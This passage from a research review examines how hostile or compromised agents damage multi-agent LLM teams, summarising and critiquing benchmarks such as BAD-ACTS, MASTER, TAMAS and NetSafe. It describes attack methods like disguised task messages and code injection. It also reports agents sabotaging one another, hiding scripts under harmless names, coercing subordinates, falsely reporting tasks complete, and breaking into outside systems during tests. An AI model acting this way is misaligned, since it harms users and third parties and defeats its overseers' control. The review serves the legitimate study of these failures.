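This can never be lower than *c* or *t*. With *c* = 0.4 and *t* = 0.7, for example, it is 0.82. A combined rate below the rate for testing alone means the compromised agents interfered with each other, unless the difference is due to chance.

Wang and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for this. Each compromised agent has to serve both the user's program and the secret task, and more agents with this conflict may produce more hesitation. ChatDev's testing agents also keep the output of earlier phases in memory, and the malicious code that has built up by then may trigger the model's safety training. Zhang and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for the falling joint danger rates in PsySafe.

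A more mundane possibility is that agents with the same secret instructions each write their own version of the function, and the versions conflict. Sorting the failed attacks by outcome would help to separate these explanations, because hesitation should lead to refusals or harmless programs, and conflicting code to programs that don't run.

In the ORBIT experiments, more compromised agents also meant less success. When two agents had to contribute separate pieces of one weakness, they succeeded in 30% of runs, compared with 72% for the single agent. Their job was harder because neither piece was dangerous alone. If each agent had independently done its part as reliably as the single agent did, both would have succeeded in about 52% of runs (0.72²). The measured rate was lower, which suggests that coordination was also difficult.

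### How teams recover from errors

Huang and colleagues instead studied how much worse a team does its normal work when one member keeps making mistakes. They used two methods to create the mistakes. AutoTransform rewrites an agent's role text so that the agent makes subtle errors by itself. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and corrupts its messages on the way to the others, which gives exact control over the number and kind of errors. By default, it replaces a fifth of the lines or sentences in every message from the chosen agent.

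They tested six agent systems with three kinds of structure, on programming, mathematics, translation and judging the quality of texts:

| Structure | How agents communicate | Systems | Average fall in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A higher agent directs or judges others, who also talk to each other | MAD, AgentVerse | 5.5% |
| Flat | All agents talk to each other as equals | CAMEL, SPP | 10.5% |
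| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 23.7% |

The order was the same for both methods and both backbone models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The exact sizes of the falls are less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams under the two methods, which can't average 5.5%.

Huang and colleagues attribute the result to the number of answers the higher agent sees. In MAD, two agents debate and a judge decides, so if one debater is faulty, the judge still has the other's answer. In Self-collaboration, one coder writes the program and a tester checks it, so if the coder is faulty, the team has no other version to use. Its programming score fell from 76.2 to 43.3 under AutoTransform.

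The comparison therefore confounds structure with redundancy. It also confounds structure with task type, because Self-collaboration and SPP did only programming, while both hierarchical systems did all four tasks. Programming results fell the most, by an average of 22.6%, compared with 4.7% for translation. Depending on how Huang and colleagues averaged the results, the difference in tasks could make the linear and flat structures look worse than they are.

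Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, found a different ranking of team structures when they dropped, delayed or damaged messages between normal agents in more than 29,000 runs. Flat teams completed 53.0% of their tasks, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. The flat team had a second route by which the worker's evidence could reach the agent that made the final decision, whereas the hierarchical team had only one supervisor and one worker, with no such route. Almost all of the flat team's advantage came from faults at the point where this route existed. When faults occurred earlier, the structures differed by less than one percentage point. In both experiments, a spare copy of the information helped teams recover, but the name of the structure was a poor guide to whether a team had one.

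Recovery also depends on whether another agent detects the fault. In three of Huang and colleagues' six systems, programming scores rose when AutoInject corrupted more of each message, because other agents detected the errors and requested corrections. Some teams did better with injected errors than without them. In one CAMEL conversation, the user agent detected an injected mistake and requested a fix, and the assistant agent corrected both that mistake and an older one.

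A capable model can make the faults harder to notice. On GPT-3.5, AutoTransform lowered performance by 11.4% and AutoInject by 12.1%. On GPT-4o, the drops were 18.2% and 11.3%. Huang and colleagues attribute AutoTransform's larger effect on GPT-4o to that model following its faulty role more closely. When other agents asked GPT-3.5 for corrections, it sometimes stopped following its instruction to make errors.

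### Why an error rate is not a harm rate

An agent that makes errors spoils the user's program, while one that hides a harmful function in the program usually needs it to work so that the user will run it. The two therefore have opposite effects on the quality scores that developers normally check.

In the ORBIT results, the team solved 55.5% of its assigned faults when all its agents were normal and 56.0% when one was compromised, although the compromised agent hid a security weakness in 72% of runs. The team's success rate on its normal work therefore didn't show that an agent was compromised. Wang and colleagues likewise found that their attack didn't substantially lower the quality of the software.

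Bowers, Khapre and Kalita (2025), in *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development*, show which checks miss this kind of harm. They left the role texts alone and inserted a function that tries to steal a password file after the coder agent had written its program. The table shows how often the function was still there at the end:

| Backbone model | Inserted once, coder and tester | Inserted after every draft, coder and tester | Inserted after every draft, with a reviewer |
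|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 24.4% | 100% | About 95% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 100% | About 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.5% | 100% | 6.7% |

The tester checked only whether the program worked, and it still worked with the extra function. With the two weaker models, a single insertion often disappeared by accident because the original code failed its tests and the coder wrote a new version without the function. GPT-4.1-mini's better code usually passed the first time, so the function stayed and the attack succeeded more often.

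Adding a reviewer made a large difference with GPT-4.1-mini, even though the reviewer's instructions mentioned correctness but not security. It made almost no difference with the weaker models. The inserted function was easy to recognise, so these results may not hold for subtler code. But they help explain why a compromised testing phase is so dangerous in ChatDev, since the attacker then controls the last check, the one that might have caught the function.

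A team that recovers well from errors can still deliver malware. Huang and colleagues found that the performance of hierarchical systems, a group that includes AgentVerse, fell by only 5.5% with a faulty agent. When Wang and colleagues tested AgentVerse with compromised agents, it delivered a program with a working harmful function in 45% of cases.

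## Benchmarks with one hostile agent among normal ones

A compromised agent in a software team can often do the damage itself, for example by writing the malicious code, so its success is weak evidence that it influenced its teammates. Other benchmarks measure that influence by making one agent hostile and scoring what the normal agents do. Normal agents often carry out harmful actions that a teammate presents as ordinary work, and they often accept false information. They seem much more resistant to content that is openly prejudiced or dangerous.

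### A goal that only a teammate can carry out

BAD-ACTS, the benchmark by Nöther and colleagues, gives the hostile agent a goal that it has no means of achieving alone. A hostile weather agent may want the team to buy a 3D printer, for example, but only the ticketing agent can make purchases. The benchmark has 238 core actions across five environments:

| Environment | Agents | How messages travel | Example of a target action |
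|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 5 | Any agent to any other | Buy something the user didn't ask for |
| Personal assistant | 5 | Through a planner | Retrieve a private note |
| Financial article writing | 6 | Through a chief editor and an editor | Call an investment risk-free |
| Code generation | 7 | Through a chief executive | Delete one of the user's files |
| Debate | 5 | In a fixed order | Get the group to agree on a given answer |

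In one travel-planning example, the hostile agent's role is to recommend activities, and its goal is to get the messaging agent to email a film star while posing as a former US president. It starts with genuine suggestions for sights and restaurants. Once the trip is nearly planned, it proposes a special event and asks the messaging agent to draft an invitation in the former president's style. The messaging agent sends the email under his name. Nothing in the conversation looks like an attack, because the request resembles the agents' other requests to each other.

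The actions vary widely in seriousness. One succeeds if an article includes a picture of an all-knowing guru, and another if a program uses a particular software library. The success rate therefore measures the hostile agent's control over its teammates better than it measures damage.

Most targets are so specific that a normal team would rarely reach them by accident. The debates are an exception, because the agents discuss multiple-choice medical questions and could choose the target answer by mistake. In the paper's example, a normal agent proposed the target answer before the hostile agent had spoken. Two other normal agents then preferred the correct answer, and the group switched to the wrong one only after the hostile agent argued for it. A run without a hostile agent would show how many of the hostile agent's apparent successes in debates are ordinary errors.

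### How much the choice of position adds

The second column below gives the paper's main measure, success from at least one position in the team. The third gives the average over all positions, and the last gives the rate for a prompt injection, in which an order to carry out the action follows the user's request:

| Model | At least one position | Average position | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
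| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.7% | 41.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 42.1% | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5 | 70.8% | 32.9% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.6% | 31.4% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.4% | 32.0% | Not reported |
| Mistral Nemo | 58.7% | 26.5% | 57.8% |
| Command-R | 48.6% | 24.6% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3 | 40.1% | 22.4% | 40.6% |

The third column is the plain mean of the five environments, recalculated from the appendix. The other two columns were evidently calculated the same way. The appendix gives higher overall averages, such as 52.3% for Llama 3.1 70B, 52.7% for GPT-4.1 and 27.9% for Qwen3. These can't be correct averages of the environments, because GPT-4.1's highest rate in any environment is 50.3%.

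Success rates are roughly half as high when averaged over the hostile agent's positions as when a case counts as a success if any position succeeds. Most of that difference comes from the number of attempts. In code generation, a hostile agent running on GPT-4.1 succeeded in 28.2% of cases on average across positions. If outcomes at the six possible positions were independent, at least one would succeed in 1 − (1 − 0.282)⁶, or about 86%, of cases. The measured rate of at least one success was 81.2%.

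In tests by Nöther and colleagues, prompt injections were more effective per attempt than hostile agents on all six models tested with both attacks. Nöther and colleagues conclude that hostile agents are much more effective, but their comparison gives the hostile agent several attempts per action and the injection only one. A hostile agent is the greater threat to a team only if the attacker can choose a good position or keep trying until an attempt works.

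The researchers also tested a weaker attack that hides the order in a tool's output. It succeeded in 30.9% of cases with Llama 3.1 70B and 37.6% with Qwen3, not counting the debates, which use no tools. In the personal assistant environment, it succeeded in 73.5% of cases with Qwen3, while a hostile agent succeeded from at least one position in only 20.4% of cases. Qwen3 was apparently more likely to follow orders from tools than from other agents in that environment.

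### Authority over other agents

The most effective hostile agents were usually those whose job is to give instructions. In code generation, a hostile chief executive got the programmer to carry out the target action in 83.3% of cases, and no other agent exceeded 27.8%. For actions on the user's files, the chief executive succeeded in 72.4% of cases and the next best agent in 17.2%. Nöther and colleagues suggest that teammates expect a planner to delegate tasks but would find the same request unusual from a specialist.

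This agrees with *Evil Geniuses*, where malicious executives did the most damage. Authority matters most when the hostile agent depends on others to act. In the ChatDev tests by Wang and colleagues, the testing phase was the most dangerous, but its agents could change the program directly, without persuading anyone.

A specialist can still have influence if the right agents handle its work. In financial article writing, a hostile writer succeeded in 93.9% of cases where the target was the chief editor or the editor, slightly more than either editor achieved when hostile. Both editors have to handle the writer's text. A hostile researcher, whose notes reach them much earlier, succeeded in 18.2% of cases.

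Nöther and colleagues also argue that safety training protects better against harmful text than against harmful actions. Their figures support this only in part. GPT-4.1 teams produced toxic content about as often as they deleted files (75.0% and 71.4% of cases), and Llama 3.1 70B teams infringed copyright in 95.8%. The rates were consistently high for actions that look harmless on their own. GPT-4.1 teams inserted unwanted advertisements in 92.9% of cases, and the hostile agent got them to refuse a reasonable user request in 96.3%.

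### Better models or better manipulators

Across the eight models, hostile agents succeeded more often where the model also produced better ordinary work. Nöther and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models are more vulnerable. However, the hostile agent always ran on the same model as its teammates, so a more capable model also made the hostile agent better at manipulation. For the same reason, the low overall success rate of hostile agents on Qwen3 may mean either that its normal agents resist manipulation well or that its hostile agents are bad at it. In travel planning, though, Qwen3 had the highest rate, at 94.6%.

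Testing every hostile model against every normal model would separate the hostile model's effect from the normal model's. Until someone does that, the results can be used to rank whole teams, but not to compare how well individual models resist a hostile agent.

### Hostile traits that pass through the whole team

A hostile agent can also arise during a conversation. In *MASTER*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked teams of five agents using only messages disguised as tasks. The first message is a harmless-looking task that asks the agents to introduce themselves and their neighbours, which reveals the roles and the topology. The second injects harmful traits suited to the team's field, such as healthcare or finance. The third contains a trigger that activates those traits and tells the agents to use their roles and connections.

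The attack targets between one and five agents, so it doesn't isolate a single agent's influence as BAD-ACTS does. Its results by round are still informative. The last column divides the round 1 rate by 20%, for a reason explained below:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 8 | Round 1, starting agent only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.8% | 93.8% | 99.9% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20.0% | 93.2% | 97.6% | 100% |
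| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.8% | 82.6% | 91.2% | 94% |
| Llama 3 70B | 15.0% | 64.0% | 79.0% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 19.7% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3% | 47.1% | 44.5% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.1% | 33.1% | 36.6% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 26.0% | 28.2% | 25% |

The steep rise after round 1 probably reflects how the conversation starts rather than harm spreading from agent to agent. Only one of the five agents receives the task at first, and the others stay silent until a message reaches them. No model exceeds 20% in round 1, which is the maximum if the rate is calculated over all five agents and only one has spoken. If so, Gemini's starting agent complied almost every time, and its teammates did the same once they became active.

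The last column also shows that agents who joined later were sometimes less compliant than the starting agent. GPT-4o's rate fell from about 99% for the starting agent to 77.1% for the team in round 8, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from about 77% to 44.5%. For most of the other models, the two figures are close. These results show little sign that agents became more willing to do harm because their teammates had.

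Zhu and colleagues then removed parts of the attack to see what information about roles and topology contributed. A language model judged whether each attack succeeded. Two further scores measured how well the agents kept to their corrupted roles and how well they cooperated in causing harm. These are the results in round 8:

| Version of the attack | Success | Role consistency | Harmful cooperation |
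|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 96.4% | 94.9 | 87.2 |
| Without role information | 99.5% | 82.3 | 80.7 |
| Without topology information | 96.4% | 95.0 | 41.0 |
| Ready-made attack template only | 92.2% | 89.3 | 51.2 |

This experiment doesn't support the claim in the paper's introduction that role and topology information significantly raises the success rate. Success was slightly higher without role information and unchanged without topology information, though rates were so close to 100% that there was little room for improvement. The information did change how the agents behaved after the attack had succeeded. Knowing the roles led them to use their own specialities to cause harm, and knowing the topology roughly doubled their cooperation score. The success rate doesn't measure either change, although each could make an attack more damaging.

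### Saboteurs, colluders and persuaders

A hostile agent can ruin a team's work without persuading the other agents. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested this with teams of four agents in education, law, healthcare, finance and news. The benchmark has 100 harmless tasks and 300 attack cases, 50 for each of six kinds of attack. One attack uses a "Byzantine" agent, an agent instructed by its system prompt to return false, contradictory or useless results. The term comes from computer science, where it describes a component that fails in arbitrary ways.

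With the AutoGen framework, the Byzantine agent succeeded in 20% to 70% of cases, depending on the model and how the team took turns. Misleading output or a failed task counted as success, so these figures measure spoiled work rather than harmful content. Each figure is based on only 50 cases. The normal agents almost never refused to continue, because the messages they received contained no harmful request.

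Attacks that needed two hostile agents to act together did much worse. Kavathekar and colleagues gave each colluding agent a part to play, and counted a success only if both used their malicious tools. With GPT-4o agents speaking in a fixed order, both did so in 6% of cases, but at least one did in 48%. If each had acted independently with the same probability, *p*, the second figure would imply:

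```
1 − (1 − p)² = 0.48,  so  p ≈ 0.28
both act:  p² ≈ 0.08
```

The measured 6% is close to the expected 8%, so the two agents did no better together than two that ignored each other. Collusion looks ineffective under this strict rule, but at least one harmful action took place in almost half the cases. The paper's text gives a range of 2% to 16% for successful collusion, while its table shows 0% to 34%. The 34% is also doubtful, because the paper reports that at least one agent on that team used its malicious tool in only 20% of cases.

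An attack that relied on persuasion alone never succeeded with any model or team, and Kavathekar and colleagues suggest that current agents are fairly robust to it. This is hard to reconcile with BAD-ACTS, where hostile agents also had to work through others and often succeeded. Both benchmarks used GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, so the models can't explain the difference. The form of the request is a likelier explanation. In BAD-ACTS, the hostile agent can assign a named teammate a concrete task, which is how these teams normally work, and this may be more effective than trying to persuade it.

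### Hidden saboteurs

A saboteur that returns nonsense is easy to notice. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, designed four tactics that keep an agent fluent, polite and apparently helpful:

- Suboptimal fixation promotes a defensible but inferior answer.
- Fake injection presents invented information as established fact.
- Reframing gradually moves the discussion to a different problem.
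- Execution delay raises unnecessary concerns and asks for exhaustive checks.

They placed one such agent at random in teams running on GPT-4o-mini and gave each team 100 questions from each of six sets, covering general knowledge, arithmetic, programming and biographies. The table shows the average accuracy over the six sets:

| Tactic | Decentralised | Centralised | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No saboteur | 75.8% | 70.7% | 75.8% |
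| Suboptimal fixation | 67.2% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| Fake injection | 57.0% | 61.3% | 63.7% |
| Reframing | 64.2% | 63.5% | 64.5% |
| Execution delay | 74.5% | 71.0% | 74.7% |

Fake injection did the most damage, especially in decentralised teams, where agents discuss the problem as equals and vote. These teams' programming score fell from 84% to 55%. In one of the paper's examples, the saboteur recommends a software library that doesn't exist, the others agree to use it, and the program fails. A central coordinator limited the loss, perhaps because a single specialist's claims reached fewer agents.

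Execution delay hardly changed accuracy, but it made the teams use more tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. Token use rose by 56% in the decentralised structure, 49% in the layered one and 25% in the centralised one. Xie and colleagues point out that a company selling an agent team could include such a role to increase usage; a customer who checked only the answers would not notice.

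On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a layered team's score fell from 94% to 73% under fake injection and to 69% under reframing, while centralised teams lost no more than 11 points. These results don't support the paper's description of layered teams as considerably robust, with high accuracy in arithmetic under every tactic.

### False information spreads more easily than open malice

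*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of hostile content in teams of six agents. The agents first answered a question separately, then read their neighbours' answers and revised their own over nine further rounds. One agent deliberately argued for wrong answers, and the researchers measured the accuracy of the other five.

In the most vulnerable team, the hostile agent reduced accuracy on simple factual statements from 95.0% to 66.8%. It had little effect when it defended stereotypes, and the normal agents still identified at least 99.8% of them as biased in the last round. The normal agents also had some influence on the hostile agent, whose own accuracy rose from 4.7% to 22.8% in a team where every agent could read all the others.

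Harmful content spread little even when Yu and colleagues gave five GPT-3.5 agents the dark traits from PsySafe and left only one normal. An automated tool gave the hostile agents' messages an average toxicity score of 0.920 and the normal agent's messages 0.097. However, a low toxicity score doesn't show that an agent refused to help, since a polite message can still contain useful instructions for a crime.

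Yu and colleagues call this resistance "aggregation safety" and attribute it to the safety training of the individual agents. Their results and those of BAD-ACTS are compatible if normal agents react to how a message looks. A racist argument or a violent threat is easy to recognise, whereas a false fact, an extra purchase or an email to the wrong person looks like normal work. The normal agents also resisted false claims better when they could check them. Relative to its starting level, accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% for factual statements, 7.4% for common-sense questions and 3.2% for mathematics problems.

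All the models in these five benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier. ORBIT tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, but the compromised agent could write the flawed code itself, so the test doesn't measure how well the model resists a hostile teammate.

### Topology and the position of the attacker

Yu and colleagues conclude that teams with more connections between agents are more vulnerable to false information, and they recommend using fewer connections. Their results make this doubtful, because the fully connected team did better than the star-shaped one on all three sets of questions.

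The position of the hostile agent may explain more. The paper's appendix gives a centrality score for the attacker in each team, and the scores match particular positions: the end of the chain, the top of the tree and the centre of the star. They also suggest that the outer agents in the star could message their neighbours as well as the centre. From these positions, it is possible to work out what share of the messages reaching an average normal agent came from the attacker:

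| Team | Attacker's position | Share of messages | Facts | Common sense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | One end | 10% | 93.5% → 84.2% | 64.9% → 65.4% | 86.6% → 83.7% |
| Fully connected | All equal | 20% | 94.1% → 80.4% | 63.6% → 58.3% | 87.1% → 85.8% |
| Cycle | All equal | 20% | 93.9% → 78.2% | 63.9% → 61.4% | 87.1% → 83.9% |
| Tree | Top | 17% | 93.9% → 75.0% | 63.2% → 57.5% | 87.6% → 83.0% |
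| Star | Centre | 33% | 95.0% → 66.8% | 64.1% → 53.5% | 86.7% → 84.8% |

The arrows run from the first answers to the tenth round. On facts and common sense, the chain had the lowest share of hostile messages and the best final accuracy, while the star had the highest share and the worst final accuracy. The tree did worse than its share of hostile messages would suggest. Its attacker sat between two branches, so normal agents on one side could receive messages from the other side only through the attacker. On mathematics, the differences are too small to rank the teams.

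A chain might therefore be no safer than a star if the attacker were in the middle. Testing the attacker in different positions in each team would show whether this is true, but the experiment didn't do that.

Other comparisons of topology have similar problems. Zhu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded least often in chains and most often in hierarchies, but their attack enters through one agent and takes longest to reach everyone in a chain of five. Chains may therefore seem safer partly because the attack spreads more slowly. Nöther and colleagues found personal assistant teams, which work through a central planner, safer than the hierarchical newspaper for most models. However, the instructions for the hostile personal assistants listed the travel team's members as their colleagues, which probably made them less effective. In TAMAS, the Byzantine agent's average success was 44%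 in teams with a central orchestrator and 47% in both kinds of team without one, so the structure made little difference.

Adding normal agents did not reliably reduce the attacker's influence either. In NetSafe's star network, accuracy on facts fell from 74.9% to 71.1% when the number of normal agents rose from seven to nine, though with 153 statements the drop could be chance. Adding attackers had a much clearer effect. In fully connected teams working on mathematics, accuracy was 89.4% with no attackers and 44.3% with five.

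## Harm in agent groups that were given no malicious role

In PsySafe, teams with ordinary roles did almost no harm on harmless tasks, so malicious roles accounted for nearly all of the harm on those tasks. Other experiments have found much higher rates of harm with ordinary roles, and in July 2026 agents without malicious roles broke into a real company's systems.

### Ordinary jobs with conflicting goals

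Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to a model working alone and to a team of agents running the same model. In ten of them, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a business problem that a real company had allegedly solved by breaking US law. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits. In the other two, the agents wrote software. One program recommended news on a site where false articles attracted more views, and the other decided which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget. The agents had ordinary roles, such as research director or cost analyst, but the researchers chose tasks in which business success conflicted with ethics.

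A language model graded the consultancy's proposals from 1 to 7 on principles adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Part of the gap came from single agents refusing more often, since refusals were given a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them found the same gap.

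The way a team handles refusals helps explain the result. When one agent refused to contribute, the others stopped emailing it and passed their work to agents that were taking part. A refusal that would have ended the work of an agent acting alone only removed one member from the team. Normal agents might similarly fail to stop a malicious teammate if the rest of the team can work around them.

Shen and colleagues don't claim that every model shows this gap, and their scores don't give a rate of harm. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, do give rates, for five kinds of office work and ten models. They count a failure when the agents together break a rule of the organisation, even if each agent stays within its own limits:

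| Work | Failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Compensating a customer | Payments from several agents together exceeded a shared cap | 78.3% (47 of 60) |
| Explaining an incident | The public report blamed an outside vendor for an internal fault | 20.0% (24 of 120) |
| Passing on a discount decision | The final email misstated whether the discount had approval or was awaiting it | 25.3% (38 of 150) |
| Answering a request for records | Restricted information reached someone without permission to see it | 77.8% (70 of 90) |
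| Arranging a contract review | The contract bypassed the reviewer who had the relevant policy | 62.1% (149 of 240) |

The first two tests were not fully neutral. The compensation test included an opportunistic customer, and in the incident test someone reported a false cause. The 20.0% rate applies when that person was a vice-president with power over the reviewer. When an intern made the same claim, the rate was 1.7%. A smaller test with 48 runs separated the effect of the title from the effect of the power. Power raised the reviewers' error rate by 25 percentage points and the title did not raise it, though the effect of power could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

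The other three tests needed no hostile participant. In the records test, the specialist agent could have checked what the requester was allowed to see, but did not in any of the 90 runs. But some of these failures did little damage. The contract often went to the wrong reviewer, yet the problem lasted through approval in only six of 240 runs.

High baseline failure rates limit how much a malicious role could raise them. In the compensation test, it could add at most about 22 percentage points. It could still make each overpayment much larger, but a count of broken caps would not show that.

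### Agents that sabotage one another

Sabotage, which is more serious than an overpayment, also occurs without a malicious role. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with three copies of the same Claude model. Each copy had its own virtual machine and the job of rewriting a Python program on a fourth machine in another language. The researchers gave each copy a different target language and did not mention the others. They ran 120 episodes per model and watched each group for four hours.

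All the models quickly treated the others' changes as deliberate interference and began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's user accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Some of the code copied itself. Opus 4.8 gave one of its scripts a harmless-looking name so the other agents would not find and stop it.

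Anthropic sorted the episodes by how the conflict ended. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed to stop or settle the matter. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

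Anthropic reports that sabotage was consistent across the models but gives no rate for it. The 98% does not mean that it was rare, since in some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent had already won by force before the group reversed the result and agreed to a truce. A truce could also leave users without what they had asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a speed contest between the languages, and the losers abandoned their assigned language.

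The agents' instructions caused this conflict, although each was harmless by itself. Anthropic did not run a comparison with one agent ordered to sabotage the others, so the experiment can't show how much worse a malicious role would have made the conflict.

In other experiments, agents caused harm because they were similar. In a pricing game, between three and eight agents sold the same goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and they still matched prices to the penny through a public list when they didn't. In a test with a shared job queue, agents flooded the system with requests, and in one run it accepted only 117 out of 2.4 million. Many copies of a model are likely to make the same choice at the same time, so behaviour that would be a nuisance from one agent can do more harm in a group.

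Honest teams can also reach wrong conclusions. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, with the decisive facts known only to individual members. Mythos 5 groups chose the better option in about 85% of episodes, while groups running on the other models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time, so a team's accuracy can fall a long way without a liar in it. In a separate test, one of four scripted sources lied to an agent choosing routes. Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85% as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. The two tasks differ, so their scores aren't comparable.

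### Coercion in simulated workplaces

*Dark Triad and Seven Deadly Sins*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, describes similar behavior in simulated workplaces. Models formed coalitions, took credit for others' work and issued ultimatums without being instructed to coerce. The abstract gives no rates, so it shows only that this can happen. It also reports that the same model refused to coerce when the prompt stressed ethics but wrote complete plans for coercion when the prompt called for deference. Many companies would consider deference a reasonable trait for an assistant, so a role text may have this effect without mentioning anything malicious.

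*Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* describes a benchmark that puts a model in charge of a subordinate agent that refuses to complete a task. Every non-Anthropic model escalated to threats, and Grok and Gemini also falsely reported that the task was complete. Anthropic's models did neither. The other models were highly coercive when the prompt presented the two agents as manager and subordinate instead of as peers. This framing also made models more likely to recognise that they were being tested, which makes the result harder to interpret.

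Claude models avoided threats in one test but sabotaged their peers in another. The tests differ in several ways, including whether the other agent was refusing to work or undoing what Claude had done. A model may therefore behave well towards a subordinate but badly towards a rival.

### Friendly and hostile use in Agents of Chaos

The agents in these experiments had fixed tasks. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues instead let researchers interact freely with six agents that had email accounts, a chat server, persistent memory files and unrestricted shell access, so they could run any command on their own machines. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, and none had a malicious role.

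Of the paper's 16 cases, 11 show failures and five show attacks that did not work as planned. Most of the failures began with a hostile person. One researcher obtained a list of 124 emails by creating a false sense of urgency. Another changed a display name to match an owner's and got the agent to delete its own memory files. A third sent large attachments until the email server stopped working. These cases show how agents respond to attackers, so they correspond to the malicious user in *Shadows in the Code* rather than to the compromised agent.

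Only a few problems arose in friendly use:

- An agent named Ash published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. A researcher then used this mistake to pressure Ash into deleting records and agreeing to leave the server.
- An agent named Quinn repeatedly broke off its answers to harmless questions about politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. The model provider's service had cut the answers short with an unexplained error.
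- Agents responded to simple monitoring requests by starting background programs with no end point. Two agents that had instructions to answer each other's messages kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

The last example is only partly friendly, because the researchers were trying to cause a loop. They got the idea from an earlier incident, but later found that a person had been prompting the agents in that incident every few messages.

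In another case, a researcher who did not own Ash asked it to keep a secret, then pressed it to delete the email that contained the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email setup after the researcher approved this twice. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The case is hard to classify because the researcher used pressure but no deception, and the agent's choice of remedy did most of the damage.

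The closest thing to a malicious role came from a researcher who persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" and keep a link to it in memory. The researcher had no access to Ash's system prompt but could still edit the document, and Ash treated the researcher's text as its own rules. Later edits added holidays with special rules. On one of them, Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also removed people from the chat server and sent the constitution to another agent without being asked.

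Contact between agents sometimes helped. One researcher separately asked two agents to move a file, and one refused while the other complied. When the agents discussed the request, the one that had refused warned the other that it looked like manipulation, and they agreed to be more careful.

### Three incidents outside the laboratory

In August 2026, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a non-profit, reviewed three incidents that affected real organisations. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group of agents can lack safety properties that each member has.

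The first took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents working on separate tasks turned a shared software server into a message board, where they exchanged tools and login details. They reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they expected to find the test answers there.

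OpenAI attributes the incident to impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goals. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. A research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents caused most of the activity. OpenAI also found that its training had rewarded similar shortcuts.

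It's less clear how much the agents influenced one another. One agent reasoned that it should continue the attack because its peers were doing so. But Anderson points out that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The messages may have encouraged bad behavior that had started without them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered the second incident on 28 July 2026, during its security tests. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to persuade its maintainer, who refused the code. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone.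 It also left messages for other agents on the same challenge, and later agents reused its accounts.

The third incident was an espionage campaign by a hacking group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic disclosed it in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. As Anderson summarises it, the group used Claude to divide the campaign into tasks that each looked harmless on their own and gave these to other Claude agents. As a result, neither the agents' refusals nor Anthropic's monitoring stopped the tasks.

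### What the incidents show about malicious roles

Like the cases in *Agents of Chaos*, these incidents show that agents without a malicious role can do harm but not how often, because incident reports usually leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong. AISI's report is unusual in giving the total. One of the ten runs involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves nine for Mythos 5:

```
Mythos 5:       9 of 43 runs ≈ 21%
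GPT-5.6 Sol:    1 of 35 runs ≈  3%
other models:   0 of 44 runs =  0%
```

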